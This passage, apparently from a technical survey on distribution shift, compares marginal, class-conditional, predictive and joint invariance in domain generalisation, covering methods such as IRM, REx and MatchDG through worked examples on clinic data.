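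If generalised label shift holds, the target's features match the reweighted source features, and training aims for this match. But the match implies generalised label shift only under extra conditions, for example when each class occupies its own region of feature space in both environments.

They also prove two bounds. If generalised label shift holds, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the largest per-class error on the source, which follows at once from the argument above. Without that assumption, for k classes,

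|source error − target error| ≤ D · (largest per-class source error) + 2(k − 1) · Δ

where D is the sum of the absolute differences in class frequency and Δ is the largest change in any rate at which the classifier mistakes one class for another. Take the screening model again, with Δ = 0 and disease rates of 20% and 5%. D is 0.3, so the error can change by at most 2.6 points. It actually changes by 0.6.

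On four standard benchmarks with fairly balanced classes, reweighting improved adversarial training by only 1 to 3 points. The gains were 5.6 to 9.3 points when half of the source classes were cut to 30% of their size. On the unbalanced version of Office-Home, a dataset of household and office object pictures, a network without adaptation reached 51.3% accuracy, plain adversarial training 51.8%, and the reweighted version 57.6%. Reweighting with the true class frequencies instead of estimated ones gave 60.9%, so about a third of the possible gain was lost to estimation error.

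### When the match is imperfect

Real features never match exactly. The bound of Yeom and colleagues, from the first section, allows for this by adding two terms to the pooled risk. The first accounts for changes in class frequency, weighted by the per-class risks, and the second accounts for the distance between the feature distributions within each class.

When that distance is zero, the change in risk is exactly the sum, over classes, of each class's signed change in frequency times its risk. The bound uses absolute values instead, so it is pessimistic. If the screening model moves from a pool with 20% disease to a clinic with 5%, its error falls by 0.6 points, while the bound allows a rise of up to 2.0 points.

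Yeom and colleagues cannot compute the feature distance for an unseen environment, so they replace it with a training loss that pulls each example towards the average features of its class in the other environments. They prove that the distance is at most the sum of this loss, a measure of scatter, and the diameter of the feature space, which is the largest distance between any two feature values. But the distance can never exceed the diameter, and the other two terms are never negative, so the inequality holds for any features and gives no reason to think that lowering the loss lowers the distance.

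The evidence for the loss is therefore empirical. On the VLCS image benchmark, the loss correlated at about 0.7 with the gap between target and source error during training. Adding the loss to ERM raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6% and worst-environment accuracy from 64.3% to 66.9%.

### Stable features that vary within a class

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020) argue in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* that, unlike in the examples so far, the distribution of stable features within a class often differs between domains. Suppose that patients at a rural clinic come in late, so diseased patients there have more advanced damage to the retina. The model should use this damage, but class-conditional matching would penalise it for doing so because the distribution of damage among diseased patients differs between clinics.

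In their example, the label is 1 when a stable feature c is at least 0. The model observes only x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is an offset that depends on the environment.

| Environment | Offset a | c when Y = 1 | c when Y = 0 | x₁ when Y = 1 | x₁ when Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
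| Deployment | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All the distributions are uniform over the ranges shown. In training, x₁ passes the test because the offset happens to cancel the change in c, which gives x₁ the same distribution within each class in both environments. The rule "answer 1 when x₁ is at least 1.5" makes no training errors, but in deployment it finds only a quarter of the positives and its accuracy is 62.5%. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c and predicts the label correctly in every environment, but it fails the test because the distribution of c within each class changes between the training environments.

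The cancellation is contrived, and Mahajan and colleagues prove that class-conditional matching does give a generalisable classifier when the stable feature's distribution within each class is the same in every environment. The milder harm at the rural clinic is probably more common. There, matching discards part of a good feature without replacing it with a bad one.

They also report failures where the stable feature does not vary. In a synthetic task, one feature predicts the label linearly, perfectly in one training environment, with slight noise in the other and not at all in the target. The stable feature has a more complicated relation to the label. ERM reached 57.6% on the target, and three class-conditional methods reached 55.9% to 64.7%, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points. They conjecture that the network learns the simple feature first and then shifts its distributions until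 they satisfy the penalty.

Their remedy is to match *objects* instead of classes. An object is a set of inputs that share stable features, such as several photographs of one person. The penalty is the average distance between the representations of the same object in different environments. This effectively treats each object as its own class, so variation within an ordinary class no longer matters. In the synthetic task, matching inputs with the same value of the stable feature raised target accuracy to 77.8%.

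Most datasets do not record which inputs share an object, so their algorithm, MatchDG, has to guess:

1. It pairs each input with a random input of the same class from another environment.
2. It trains a representation that moves paired inputs together and inputs of different classes apart.
3. At regular intervals it replaces each partner with the nearest input of the same class in the current representation, and continues training.
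4. When the representation has settled, it computes the final pairs and trains a classifier with a penalty on the distance between partners.

MatchDG assumes that two inputs of the same class have more similar stable features than two inputs of different classes. Mahajan and colleagues tested it on digits rotated by different angles, where the true pairs are known because each digit appears at every angle. When the training data had only the 30° and 45° rotations and the test data had 0° and 90°, accuracy was 59.7% for ERM, 69.7% for MatchDG, and 80.4% for training on the true pairs.

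The results for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays were less consistent. All the healthy training images were shifted downwards to create a spurious feature. MatchDG beat ERM by 3 points on one target hospital source, lost by 2 on another and did no better on the third. A hybrid that also used altered copies of each image as known pairs gained 9 points on the first and 4 on the third, but nothing on the second. Known pairs seem to help much more than guessed ones.

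### Conditionally invariant components

The remaining questions are how many training environments it takes to find features with stable class-conditional distributions, and how much accuracy a model loses by using only those features. A *conditionally invariant component* is a feature whose distribution given the label is the same in all the training environments and in the new environment. Such features arise when the label is a cause of the input (the anti-causal structure described in a later section) and the environment changes only some of the label's effects.

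*Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) studies linear models with a numerical label. In one example, two measurements equal the label plus an offset plus noise, and a third equals the offset plus noise. The offset is +1 in the source and −1 in the target. Ordinary regression on the source uses the first two measurements and ignores the third, which doesn't help predict the label there. Its mean squared error is 0.04 in the source and 2.6 in the target. Adding the first two measurements and subtracting twice the third cancels the offset, so the result depends only on the label and noise. A regression on this combination has a mean squared error of 0.086 in both environments.

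Marginal matching finds the combination here because the label has the same distribution in both environments. In another example, where the average label also shifted, marginal matching had a target error of 4.07, compared with 0.2 for regression without adaptation. Their class-conditional estimator uses two or more labelled training environments and requires the average prediction, given the label, to be the same in each. They also propose a hybrid that uses the class-conditional prediction as a stand-in for the label, subtracts the part of each input it explains, and applies marginal matching to the remainder.

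Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, extend the theory to classification and to changes in class frequency. Their procedure learns class-conditionally invariant features from several labelled environments, estimates the class weights from unlabelled target data as above, then retrains with those weights and the same penalty. They bound the target risk by the sum of the weighted training risk, the error in the weights and the remaining mismatch within classes.

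Only the mismatch term depends on the number of environments. If clinics differ in brightness, contrast and colour balance, but the training clinics differ only in brightness, a feature that reacts to contrast will look invariant. In a linear model with normally distributed disturbances, Wu and colleagues show that the number of training environments must grow at least in proportion to the number of independent directions in which environments can vary. Nobody knows that number for photographs from real clinics, and it could easily exceed the number of clinics.

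The loss of accuracy depends on how many input coordinates the environment leaves undisturbed. In a simplified two-class model where the environment disturbs d of the p coordinates, the gap between the best invariant classifier and the best classifier overall shrinks exponentially as p − d grows, because the disturbed coordinates then add almost nothing. The two-bit example has only one undisturbed bit, and the invariant rule scores 75% in deployment, while a rule that accounted for the colour reversal would score 90%.

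Invariant features can also help to expose other models that have failed. If class frequencies have not changed, the invariant classifier's error rate is the same in the source and the target. A sharp rise in disagreement between it and some other model therefore points to the other model. Wu and colleagues prove that

target error of the model ≥ its source error + rise in disagreement − 2 · (source error of the invariant classifier)

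Every quantity on the right is available without target labels. Suppose the model being tested outputs the colour bit and the invariant classifier outputs shape. The colour rule is wrong on 15% of the pooled training data, and it disagrees with shape on 32.5% of examples in training and 70% in deployment. The lower bound on its deployment error is 15 + 37.5 − 50 = 2.5%, which is too low to be a useful warning because the true error is 90%. If shape agreed with the label 98% of the time, the bound would be 83%.

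## Predictive invariance: the same label distribution given the features

Class-conditional matching would penalise a model for using retinal damage, because patients at the rural clinic come in late and have more of it. Predictive invariance lets the features follow any distribution, so the model may use retinal damage as long as patients with the same features have the same probability of disease at every clinic.

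The idea comes from research on causation, which usually starts from a short list of measured variables, so the learner only has to choose which ones to use and does not have to construct features.

### Invariant causal prediction

A *direct cause* of Y is a direct input to the mechanism that produces Y. If a change of environment doesn't alter that mechanism, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same, however the other variables change. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use this fact in reverse, looking for sets of variables that predict Y in the same way in every environment and inferring the causes from those sets. The simpler of their two procedures for linear models has three steps.

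1. For every subset S of the variables, fit a regression of Y on S to the pooled data.
2. Test whether the residuals, the part of Y that the regression leaves unexplained, have the same mean and variance in every environment. Keep S if the test finds no difference.
3. Output the variables that appear in every subset kept.

Suppose that Y equals X₁ plus noise and X₂ equals Y plus noise, where each noise term has variance 1. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Two environments differ only in the variance of X₁, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

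| Subset | Best predictor, environment 1 | Best predictor, environment 2 | Error variance in each | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | No |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | 0.67 · X₂ | 0.83 · X₂ | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
| Both | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

The two subsets kept have only X₁ in common, so the output is X₁, the true cause.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 95%. The output is the intersection of all subsets that pass, so with at least that probability it contains only direct causes. It may miss some of them. With a single environment, for example, every subset passes trivially, including the empty one, so the output is empty.

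Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied clearly more under interventions on other genes than without them, which ruled out the empty subset. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity. However, the search takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each variable and exceeds a million with twenty variables.

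### Worst-case risk

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, want to predict Y in a new environment, whether or not their variables are causes. They run a similar search but keep the accepted subset with the lowest validation error. In the example, they would use both variables, which halves the error variance. This works as long as the relation between Y and X₂ stays the same in deployment. If the noise in X₂ rises to variance 9, the average of X₁ and X₂ has error variance 2.5, while X₁ alone still has 1.

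They also prove the main result in favour of predictive invariance. Let S* be a set of variables such that P(Y given X_S*) is the same in every training environment, and consider all environments that share this conditional distribution, however the other variables are distributed. The mean of Y given X_S* has the lowest worst-case squared error of any predictor over these environments.

The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which X_S* and Y keep their joint distribution but the other variables are noise, independent of both. No predictor has lower risk than the invariant predictor in the second environment, because only X_S* is informative about Y there. The invariant predictor ignores the other variables, so its risk is the same in both environments. Every other predictor's worst-case risk is therefore at least as high as the invariant predictor's.

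In the two-bit example with balanced classes, the twin is an environment where colour agrees with the label half the time. No predictor can exceed 75% accuracy there, and the shape rule has 75% accuracy in every environment.

*When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) extends the argument from subsets of variables to learned features. The extension requires each environment to have a modified version in which the rest of the input gives no information about the label beyond what the features give. The paper's example is a photograph of a dog on grass. If studio photographs of the same dog in the same light count as possible environments, the animal's appearance is the right feature, because the studio removes the information in the background. If every possible photograph shows an animal in its natural habitat,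 the background is always informative, and ignoring it is no longer optimal. If the possible environments include complete darkness, the animal's appearance is not invariant.

The result depends most on the assumption that the mechanism producing Y doesn't change. If that holds and the inputs include every direct cause of Y, the direct causes can serve as S*. The assumption fails if, for example, a clinic adopts a new diagnostic threshold. The result can also fail if a hidden variable affects both Y and the inputs and varies between environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that the training data can be used to check whether a set is invariant in training, but not whether it will be in deployment. They believe that nothing useful can be proved about unseen environments without an assumption like this.

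A predictor with a worst-case guarantee may also not perform better on average. Suppose a linear model has one unstable variable, an effect of Y whose strength is drawn at random for each environment. If the average strength is zero, regression on S* alone does at least as well on average as regression on all the pooled variables. If the average is not zero, the proof of this result requires the strength to vary enough between environments. A strong, nearly constant effect is worth using for prediction unless the developer has reason to fear an environment where it reverses.

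### Invariant risk minimisation

Photographs don't come as a list of meaningful variables. The same blood vessel falls on different pixels in different images, so a search over subsets of pixels is useless. Arjovsky and colleagues search over representations instead. Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), looks for a φ on which one classifier w is the best possible in every training environment at once:

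minimise Σ over e of Rₑ(w∘φ), where w∘φ is the predictor w(φ(X))

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier has a lower risk on φ(X) than w

This is a two-level problem, because checking each constraint means solving another optimisation problem.

With squared error or cross-entropy loss, the best classifier outputs the mean of Y given the features. IRM's constraint therefore requires that, for each feature value, this mean is the same in every environment where the value occurs. When Y has two classes, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the constraint is equivalent to predictive invariance. For a numerical label, the constraint is weaker. If Y equals X₁ plus noise, and the noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, X₁ satisfies IRM's constraint because the mean of Y given X₁ is the same in both, but invariant causal prediction rejects X₁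 because the residual variance differs.

The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so they replace it with a penalty. Doubling the features and halving the classifier's weights leaves the predictions unchanged, which means that w can be fixed at the number 1 and φ can output the prediction itself. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

Σ over e of [ Rₑ(φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

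The slope is zero when multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the risk in that environment.

The squared slope shrinks smoothly as φ scales an unstable feature down to zero. The distance between w and each environment's best classifier would be a more obvious penalty, but it stays large until the scaling factor is exactly zero, because the best classifiers offset a tiny factor with huge weights.

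In the two-bit example, take the loss ½(φ − Y)². The slope is then the average of (φ − Y) · φ. If φ outputs k times the colour bit, the slope is k(k − 0.8) in the first training environment and k(k − 0.6) in the second. Both are zero only when k = 0, which means φ ignores colour. If φ outputs k times the shape bit, the slope is k(k − 0.5) in both environments, so k = 0.5 makes both zero. IRMv1 with a large λ therefore selects shape here.

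On the coloured digits, IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in deployment. In deployment, ERM reached 17.1% and the network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0%. However, Kamath and colleagues point out that IRMv1's hyperparameters, including λ, were chosen using accuracy in the deployment environment, which developers cannot measure when that environment is unknown. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional matching could in principle solve this task equally well, because the mix of digits and the class frequencies are the same in every environment.

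### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). One version minimises the worst weighted combination of the training risks, where the weights must sum to 1 but may be negative. Negative weights represent environments beyond the training ones, where the differences seen in training are larger.

For example, the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training environments. With weights of −1 and 2, its extrapolated error is 2 × 20 − 10 = 30%, which is its true error in an environment where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time. The shape rule's error stays at 25% under any weights that sum to 1. Without negative weights, colour's worst-case error is 20%, so a learner that compared only these two rules would choose colour. If weights as low as −0.5 are allowed, colour's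 worst-case error rises to 25%, the same as shape's.

V-REx, the version that the paper recommends as simpler and more stable, minimises the risk plus β times the variance of the training risks. At β = 0 it is ERM, and increasing β shifts the emphasis towards making the risks equal. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) note that V-REx lacked theoretical support and analyse a slightly altered penalty instead.

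Equal risk and predictive invariance are different conditions. In the example with noise variances of 10 and 20, predicting Y by X₁ is the right rule in both environments, yet its squared error is twice as large in the second. V-REx penalises this difference, which a learner could reduce by predicting less well in the environment with less noise. But the penalty can also detect errors that the IRM constraint misses, such as poor predictions on inputs that are more common in one environment. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reports that V-REx's inventors see this robustness to covariate shift as its main advantage over IRM.

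### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities are correct on average. For example, 90% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of disease have the disease. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald et al., 2021) connects calibration to predictive invariance. If a classifier is calibrated in every training environment, a given output corresponds to the same probability of disease in each of them, so Y is independent of E given the output. Conversely, if a classifier's outputs satisfy predictive invariance, replacing each output with the probability of disease among the patients who receive it calibrates the classifier in every training environment, without increasing its squared error in any of them.

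Developers can use this to check any trained model. Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance of illness to a group of patients, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The model may be right on average, but it is probably relying on something that differs between the hospitals. In the two-bit example, ERM estimated a 35% chance that Y is +1 when shape is +1 and colour is −1. The true figure is 25% in the first training environment and 43% in the second. The shape rule estimates 75% for all examples with shape +1, and 75% of those examples do have Y = +1 in both environments.

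A model can be calibrated without being accurate. Predicting a clinic's average disease rate for every patient there is perfectly calibrated within that clinic, so Wald and colleagues combine their calibration penalty with an ordinary loss. For linear classifiers on normally distributed features, they prove that a classifier calibrated across enough sufficiently varied environments must give the spurious features zero weight. Their causal model has no hidden variables and no direct effect of the environment on Y.

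### When only the class frequencies change

Clinics with different disease rates violate that last condition. In the two-bit example, suppose the shape bit still agrees with the label 75% of the time within each class, and only the share of positives changes.

| Share of positives | Chance that Y is +1 when shape is +1 | Chance that Y is +1 when shape is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
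| 90% | 96% | 75% |

The first column follows from Bayes' rule. When 90% of examples are positive, 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 of all examples are positive with shape +1, and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 are negative with shape +1. The probability of a positive label given shape +1 is therefore 0.675 / 0.7, or about 96%. A positive label is as likely given shape +1 at 10% positives as it is given shape −1 at 50% positives.

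Shape therefore fails the predictive test under label shift, as it did in the first section. If half the examples are positive in the first training environment and 90% in the second, with colour behaving as before, no representation of the two bits passes the test, including a constant one. Reweighting the training data to make the classes equally common fixes this here, and the section on causal structure explains when reweighting is justified.

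V-REx does not have this difficulty. The shape rule's error rate is 25% whatever the share of positives, so its variance penalty is zero. But if a predictor errs more on one class than the other, its risk changes with the class frequencies, and V-REx penalises it.

### Solutions that pass IRMv1 without being invariant

IRMv1 always has an acceptable predictor, even where IRM has none. A predictor that always outputs zero has a slope of zero in every environment, because multiplying its output by any number leaves it unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that IRMv1 accepts this predictor even though it isn't invariant, and they expected the risk term to rule out such cases.

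Kamath and colleagues found a case that the risk term favours by changing the numbers in the two-bit example. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time everywhere. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in deployment. Shape is therefore the better feature in training as well as in deployment.

By symmetry, a predictor needs only two numbers. Let a be its output when both bits are +1 and b its output when shape is +1 and colour is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. If colour agrees with the label with probability q, the slope is zero when

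a²(0.1 + 0.8q) + b²(0.9 − 0.8q) = a(q − 0.1) + b(0.9 − q)

Both sides are linear in q, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation at two values of q satisfies it at every value, and adding training environments of this kind doesn't eliminate any solutions. Comparing the terms in q gives 0.8(a² − b²) = a − b, so either a = b or a + b = 1.25. With a = b, the remaining terms give the zero predictor and the shape predictor, whose output always has magnitude 0.8. With a + b = 1.25, they give two more solutions that depend on colour. One of these, a = 0.956 and b = 0.294, has the lowest training loss of the four, so IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows.

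| Predictor | Loss in training 1 | Loss in training 2 | Loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The IRMv1 predictor depends on colour more than the ERM predictor does. In each environment, IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions by a single factor would reduce the loss. In both training environments, this predictor is too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the derivative of the loss with respect to that factor. IRM compares the mean of Y at each output separately, so it rules out this predictor, and a calibration check would too.

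The failure affects only confidence. The first three predictors in the table all answer with the shape bit, so their accuracy is 90% everywhere. In deployment, the IRMv1 predictor is almost certain of its answer whenever the bits agree, but is then right only half the time. In neural networks trained on coloured digits with these proportions, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, not worse, so training reproduced only part of the theoretical failure.

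Small samples cause another problem. In a finite dataset, the shape bit never agrees with the label at exactly the same rate in every environment. With the penalty enforced exactly, changing the proportions in three training environments by at most half a percentage point replaced the only useful solution with one that outputs zero for every input. A moderate λ avoids this, but there is no established way to choose it without deployment data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports the opposite problem, in which the penalty is close to zero but the predictions are not invariant because each environment has too little data.

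The IRMv1 penalty is even weaker for large networks. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the training risks sum to at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L bounds how quickly the slope can change. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has a penalty close to zero, whichever features it uses.

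IRM can select the less robust feature even when the exact constraint replaces the penalty. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features each have a perfectly stable relation to the label, but no invariant predictor can use both. The first feature is equally informative in every environment, while the second is uninformative in some because it is almost always zero there. If the second is more informative in training, IRM selects it. The loss is then below 0.47 in training but rises towards 0.50 in the worst environments, which is no better than always predicting zero. Using the first feature gives a loss of 0.47 everywhere.

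Whether a shared optimum makes a representation robust also depends on what must be optimal in every environment. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, add a similar constraint to an objective that rewards placing each class in its own region of feature space. They prove that a representation built only on an unstable feature can satisfy the constraint exactly, and that a classifier trained on it can be wrong on almost every example once the feature's relation to the label reverses.

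### Invariant near the training data, ERM elsewhere

A flexible representation can also satisfy the IRM objective by encoding training inputs and unfamiliar inputs differently. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which two groups of normally distributed features depend on the label. Given the label, the average of the invariant group is the same in every environment, while that of the environmental group varies. An unknown function mixes both groups into the observed input without losing information.

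When that function is linear, success depends on having more training environments than environmental features, a condition that the section on deployment examines. When it is nonlinear, they show that there is a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs whose environmental features lie close to those of some training environment, but makes the same predictions as ERM on all other inputs.

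With many features, normally distributed points gather at a predictable distance from their average, so almost every training input falls in the first region. There, the predictor is nearly identical to the ideal invariant one, and its IRMv1 penalty on the training data is tiny. In a new environment whose averages are far from all the training averages, almost every input falls in the second region. If the relationship between the environmental features and the label is also reversed in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero.

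For the twelfth clinic, this would mean a model that ignores brightness in photographs like those from the first eleven clinics but relies on it in photographs from a much darker room. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on the objective, but not that ordinary training would find it, and training might well favour a simpler function. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar penalties, because they all measure invariance only on the training inputs and don't constrain φ elsewhere.

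## Joint invariance, and which invariances can hold together

Marginal invariance allows the relation between features and diagnosis to change from clinic to clinic. Class-conditional invariance allows the disease rate to change, and predictive invariance allows the mix of patients to change. Joint invariance allows none of these changes, because it requires each combination of features and diagnosis to make up the same share of patients at every clinic.

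The joint distribution of features and labels splits in two ways:

P(φ(X), Y) = P(φ(X)) · P(Y given φ(X)) = P(Y) · P(φ(X) given Y)

Marginal invariance fixes the first factor of the middle expression and predictive invariance fixes the second, so together they fix the product, which is the joint distribution. The joint distribution also determines both factors, so joint invariance implies marginal and predictive invariance. By the same reasoning, joint invariance is equivalent to class-conditional invariance plus equal class frequencies across domains.

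*Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) takes the first approach and argues that methods which align only one factor of the joint distribution fail to align the joint distribution itself. Li and colleagues take the second, and claim joint invariance only if the class frequencies in deployment match those in training.

In the two-bit example with balanced classes, shape satisfies joint invariance because positive examples with shape +1 make up 37.5% of the data in every environment. Colour does not, because positive examples with colour +1 make up 45% of the data in the first training environment and 40% in the second.

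### Equal risk for every predictor and every loss

The risk of a predictor w(φ(X)) in environment e is

Rₑ = Σ over feature values z and labels y of Pₑ(z, y) · loss(w(z), y)

The risk depends on the environment only through Pₑ(z, y), so if that distribution is the same everywhere, the risk is too, for any classifier w and any loss. For example, a developer who considers a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm could compare two classifiers under that loss at one clinic and rely on the ranking at all the others.

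The other invariances guarantee less than joint invariance. Under predictive invariance, the best predictor is the same in every environment, but its risk can differ. Class-conditional invariance keeps the risk on each class constant but not the overall risk, and marginal invariance keeps constant only how often the model gives each answer.

No condition weaker than joint invariance guarantees that every predictor has equal risk across environments under every loss. For any set of feature values and any class, a predictor can flag exactly the patients with those values, and a loss can equal 1 when a flagged patient belongs to that class and 0 otherwise. The risk is then the probability that a patient has those feature values and belongs to that class. Under the guarantee, this probability is equal across environments for every set and class, so the joint distributions of features and class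 are equal too.

### The price is fixed class frequencies

If 20% of patients have retinopathy at one clinic and 5% at another, no φ can be jointly invariant across the two. A jointly invariant φ would give any predictor built on it the same error rate at both clinics. But a predictor that flags every patient ignores the features, so it can be built on any φ, and it is wrong on 80% of patients at one clinic and 95% at the other.

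Nguyen and colleagues state that a jointly invariant representation exists if and only if the class frequencies are the same in every environment. They prove the "if" part with a φ that sends every input to zero, so the condition does not guarantee a useful representation.

They consider the condition reasonable because many classification datasets have the same class distribution in every domain, usually a balanced one. But a clinic can't balance its classes the way a dataset builder can, because it doesn't choose its patients' disease rate. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) points to iWildCam, a benchmark where class frequencies differ between training environments, between individual training and test environments, and between the training and test pools.

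When the condition does hold, Nguyen and colleagues have a method for finding an informative φ. The method needs a function that turns a photograph from one clinic into a plausible photograph from another, so that the first clinic's diseased photographs take on the distribution of the second's diseased photographs, and likewise for the healthy ones. If φ gives each photograph and its transformed version the same features, it satisfies class-conditional invariance, and with equal class frequencies it also satisfies joint invariance. They train an image generator called StarGAN to make the transformations, then train φ with a penalty on the squared distance between the features of each photograph and its transformed version.

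The transformation has to preserve the class. A generator that matched the overall distribution but turned diseased retinas into healthy ones would reverse the labels, as in the earlier example from Zhao and colleagues. Training the generator on one class at a time could prevent this, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator almost always preserved the class without that constraint.

Their method averaged 98.6% accuracy on digits rotated by six different angles, with each angle held out in turn, against 97.2% for the best alternative. Most of the gain came at the two extreme angles. The method also led on two image benchmarks, with 76.4% against 74.4% on VLCS and 83.6% against 81.7% on PACS. These results support combining learned transformations with matching, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from joint invariance itself.

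### An identity that links the four

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, relate the invariances with a single equation. It uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent, so it can measure how badly a representation violates each invariance:

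I(E; φ) + I(E; Y given φ) = I(E; Y) + I(E; φ given Y)

Both sides equal the information that the features and label together carry about the environment, which measures the violation of joint invariance. The left side is the sum of the violations of marginal and predictive invariance. The right side is the sum of the difference in class frequencies and the violation of class-conditional invariance.

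When class frequencies are the same in every environment, I(E; Y) is zero. Class-conditional invariance then makes the right side zero, so a representation that has it satisfies all four invariances. The colour bit lacks class-conditional invariance. With balanced classes and two equally likely training environments, its marginal violation is zero, and its predictive and class-conditional violations are equal, at about 0.014 bits.

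When class frequencies differ between the environments, the right side cannot fall below I(E; Y), so the marginal and predictive violations add up to at least that much. If positives make up 50% of one environment and 80% of the other, the minimum is about 0.073 bits. Shape reaches this minimum with 0.017 bits of marginal violation and 0.056 bits of predictive violation. A constant φ also reaches it, with all 0.073 bits in the predictive term.

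### What can hold together when class frequencies differ

Take two classes and two environments, with shares of positives p₁ and p₂ that differ and lie strictly between 0 and 1.

**Marginal and class-conditional.** Let a(z) be the probability of feature value z among positives and b(z) its probability among negatives. Class-conditional invariance makes a and b the same in both environments, so the overall probability of z is pₑ · a(z) + (1 − pₑ) · b(z). The difference between the environments is

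(p₁ − p₂) · (a(z) − b(z))

Marginal invariance requires this to be zero. Since p₁ and p₂ differ, a(z) must equal b(z) for every z. Positives and negatives then have the same feature distribution, so φ carries no information about the label.

With three classes, an informative φ can be an exception to this result. Suppose a dark spot appears in no healthy retinas, half of those with mild disease and all of those with severe disease. One clinic has 25% healthy, 50% mild and 25% severe patients, and another has 40%, 20% and 40%. The spot is informative about the disease, yet it appears in half of all patients at both clinics and equally often within each class. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, rule out such cases by assuming that no class's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others. This example violates that assumption because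 the mild distribution is the average of the other two.

Marginal and predictive invariance together amount to joint invariance, which requires class frequencies to be the same in every environment. If the frequencies differ, no φ satisfies both, however many classes there are.

**Class-conditional and predictive.** By Bayes' rule, the odds of a positive label given z are

pₑ / (1 − pₑ) · a(z) / b(z)

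Class-conditional invariance fixes the second ratio, but the first differs between the environments, so the odds also differ unless a(z) or b(z) is zero. If one of them is zero for every feature value that occurs, each value belongs to only one class, and φ determines Y exactly. For shape +1, the second ratio is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, so the odds of a positive label are 3 to 1 when half the examples are positive and 12 to 1 when 80% are, which correspond to probabilities of 75% and 92%.

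The exception is narrow because, as Luo and Ren show, a class-conditionally invariant representation allows zero error only if the classes do not overlap in feature space. Any overlap makes some error unavoidable in both environments.

We can check these results by enumeration in the two-bit example. Suppose positives make up 50% of the first training environment and 80% of the second, and colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, respectively, as before. The four possible inputs can be grouped in fifteen ways, each giving a representation. Only the constant representation passes the marginal test, only shape and the constant pass the class-conditional test, and none passes the predictive test. The constant is therefore the only φ with two invariances, and it carries no information about Y, consistent with the first proof.

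| Combination | Equal class frequencies | Different class frequencies, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal and class-conditional | Possible, and implies joint | Only if φ carries no information about Y |
| Marginal and predictive | Possible, and equivalent to joint | Impossible |
| Class-conditional and predictive | Possible, and implies joint | Only if φ determines Y exactly |
| Joint | Possible | Impossible |

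### The same conflicts in group fairness

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have arrived at the same three conditions, with a demographic group in place of the environment. *Independence*, or demographic parity, requires the model's scores to have the same distribution in every group. *Separation*, or equalised odds, requires this only among people who share a true label, so that error rates match across groups. *Sufficiency* requires people with the same score to have the same chance of a positive label in every group. Federici and colleagues use these names for marginal, class-conditional and predictive invariance of a representation, respectively.

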